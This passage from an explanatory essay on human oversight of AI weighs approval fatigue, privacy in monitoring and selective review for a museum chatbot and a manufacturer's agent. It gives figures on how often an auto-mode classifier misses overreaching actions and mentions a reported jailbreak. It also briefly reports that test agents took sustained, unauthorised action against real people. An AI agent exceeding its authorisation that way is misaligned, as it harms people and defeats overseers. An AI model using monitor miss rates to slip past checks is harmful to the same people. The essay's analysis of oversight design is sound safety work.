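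These are strong objections to having people approve long streams of routine actions, but much weaker objections to asking them for a few decisions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a hypothetical system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. The first reviewer reads each request carefully, while the second is clicking "approve" out of habit by the time a malicious action arrives. An organisation should therefore treat a reviewer's attention as limited. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second reviewer check any long unbroken run of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates beside the defects that later turned up.

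Human monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, however alert the reviewers are. When Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions, it used only accounts whose owners had allowed the company to use their data for training and analysis. Asking permission is considerate in research, but it would work poorly for catching criminals because they have an obvious reason to refuse.

Companies also need stored conversations to check whether a jailbreak has been used to produce dangerous content. After Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and, according to SecurityWeek, found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Reading private conversations is hard to justify for a chatbot that can do almost no damage, but easier to justify when the possible harm is serious and software has already narrowed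 the search.

### Three policies for two systems

Suppose a museum has a chatbot that answers visitors' questions from public information and can't take any actions, while a manufacturer has an agent that reads and sends email, changes software and pays suppliers. Each organisation could have people approve every response or action, use automated monitors that refer some cases to people, or have no human oversight.

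| Policy | Museum chatbot | Manufacturer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| People approve everything | Visitors wait while staff prevent trivial mistakes | People can stop harm beforehand, but soon approve by habit |
| Automated monitors with human escalation | Staff read complaints and flagged conversations when convenient | People get a few important decisions, but some attacks still get through |
| No people | Acceptable while mistakes do little harm | A missed attack can continue until the damage becomes obvious |

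If the museum's chatbot has 2,000 conversations a day and a person needs one minute to approve the answers in each, approval would take about 33 hours a day. The likely harm from leaving the chatbot unmonitored is a wrong opening time or an embarrassing screenshot. The argument doesn't require anyone to watch this chatbot, because the premise about serious harm fails. The museum may still want someone to spend an hour a week reviewing complaints and a few sample conversations, mainly to improve the answers.

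The model behind a museum's chatbot may be able to do far more than discuss paintings, and a visitor could jailbreak it to get help with hacking. Museum staff are badly placed to catch this, which is a reason for the model's provider to keep monitoring. If the museum later lets the chatbot issue refunds or look up members' addresses, the museum will also need to watch it more closely.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm from an agent grows with its access and with the stakes of its task. Agents with access to high-stakes systems are becoming more common. AISI examined more than 1,000 tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and found that those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let the AI act, for instance by transferring assets, instead of only reading data. Even experts can lose control of agents.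 During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AISI's own agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

For the manufacturer's agent, the argument supports automated monitors with human escalation. Anthropic's early tests of auto mode show how much the monitor's design affects reviewers' workload. The classifier combines a fast filter with a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. If the agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day and every block goes to a person, the filter alone would cause 85 interruptions and both stages together would cause four, few enough for a reviewer to give each one proper attention.

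With both stages, the system raises fewer alerts but also misses more overreaching actions. In the same tests, the share that got through rose from 6.6 per cent with the filter alone to 17 per cent with both stages. The manufacturer should therefore not rely on the classifier for the agent's most dangerous actions. It can, for example, require a person to approve every payment to a new supplier, even if the classifier rates the payment as harmless. Reviewers should also read a sample of the agent's other work, since actions that the classifier misses don't trigger alerts.

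Large technology companies already favour selective review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft argues people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Amazon's agent platform lets a person simply confirm an action, but it can also return control to the person, who can then change the action's details. The second option would help a manufacturer whose agent has chosen the right supplier but the wrong amount.

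The manufacturer also has to decide what happens when nobody is available to review the agent's actions. Claude Code normally prompts the user after repeated blocks, but when it runs without an interface, it ends the process instead. This may waste a night's work, but it is much better than letting the agent continue. A company without reviewers at night can also restrict what the agent may do during those hours. For example, an agent that can prepare payments but not send them can safely work on invoices until someone can check the list in the morning.
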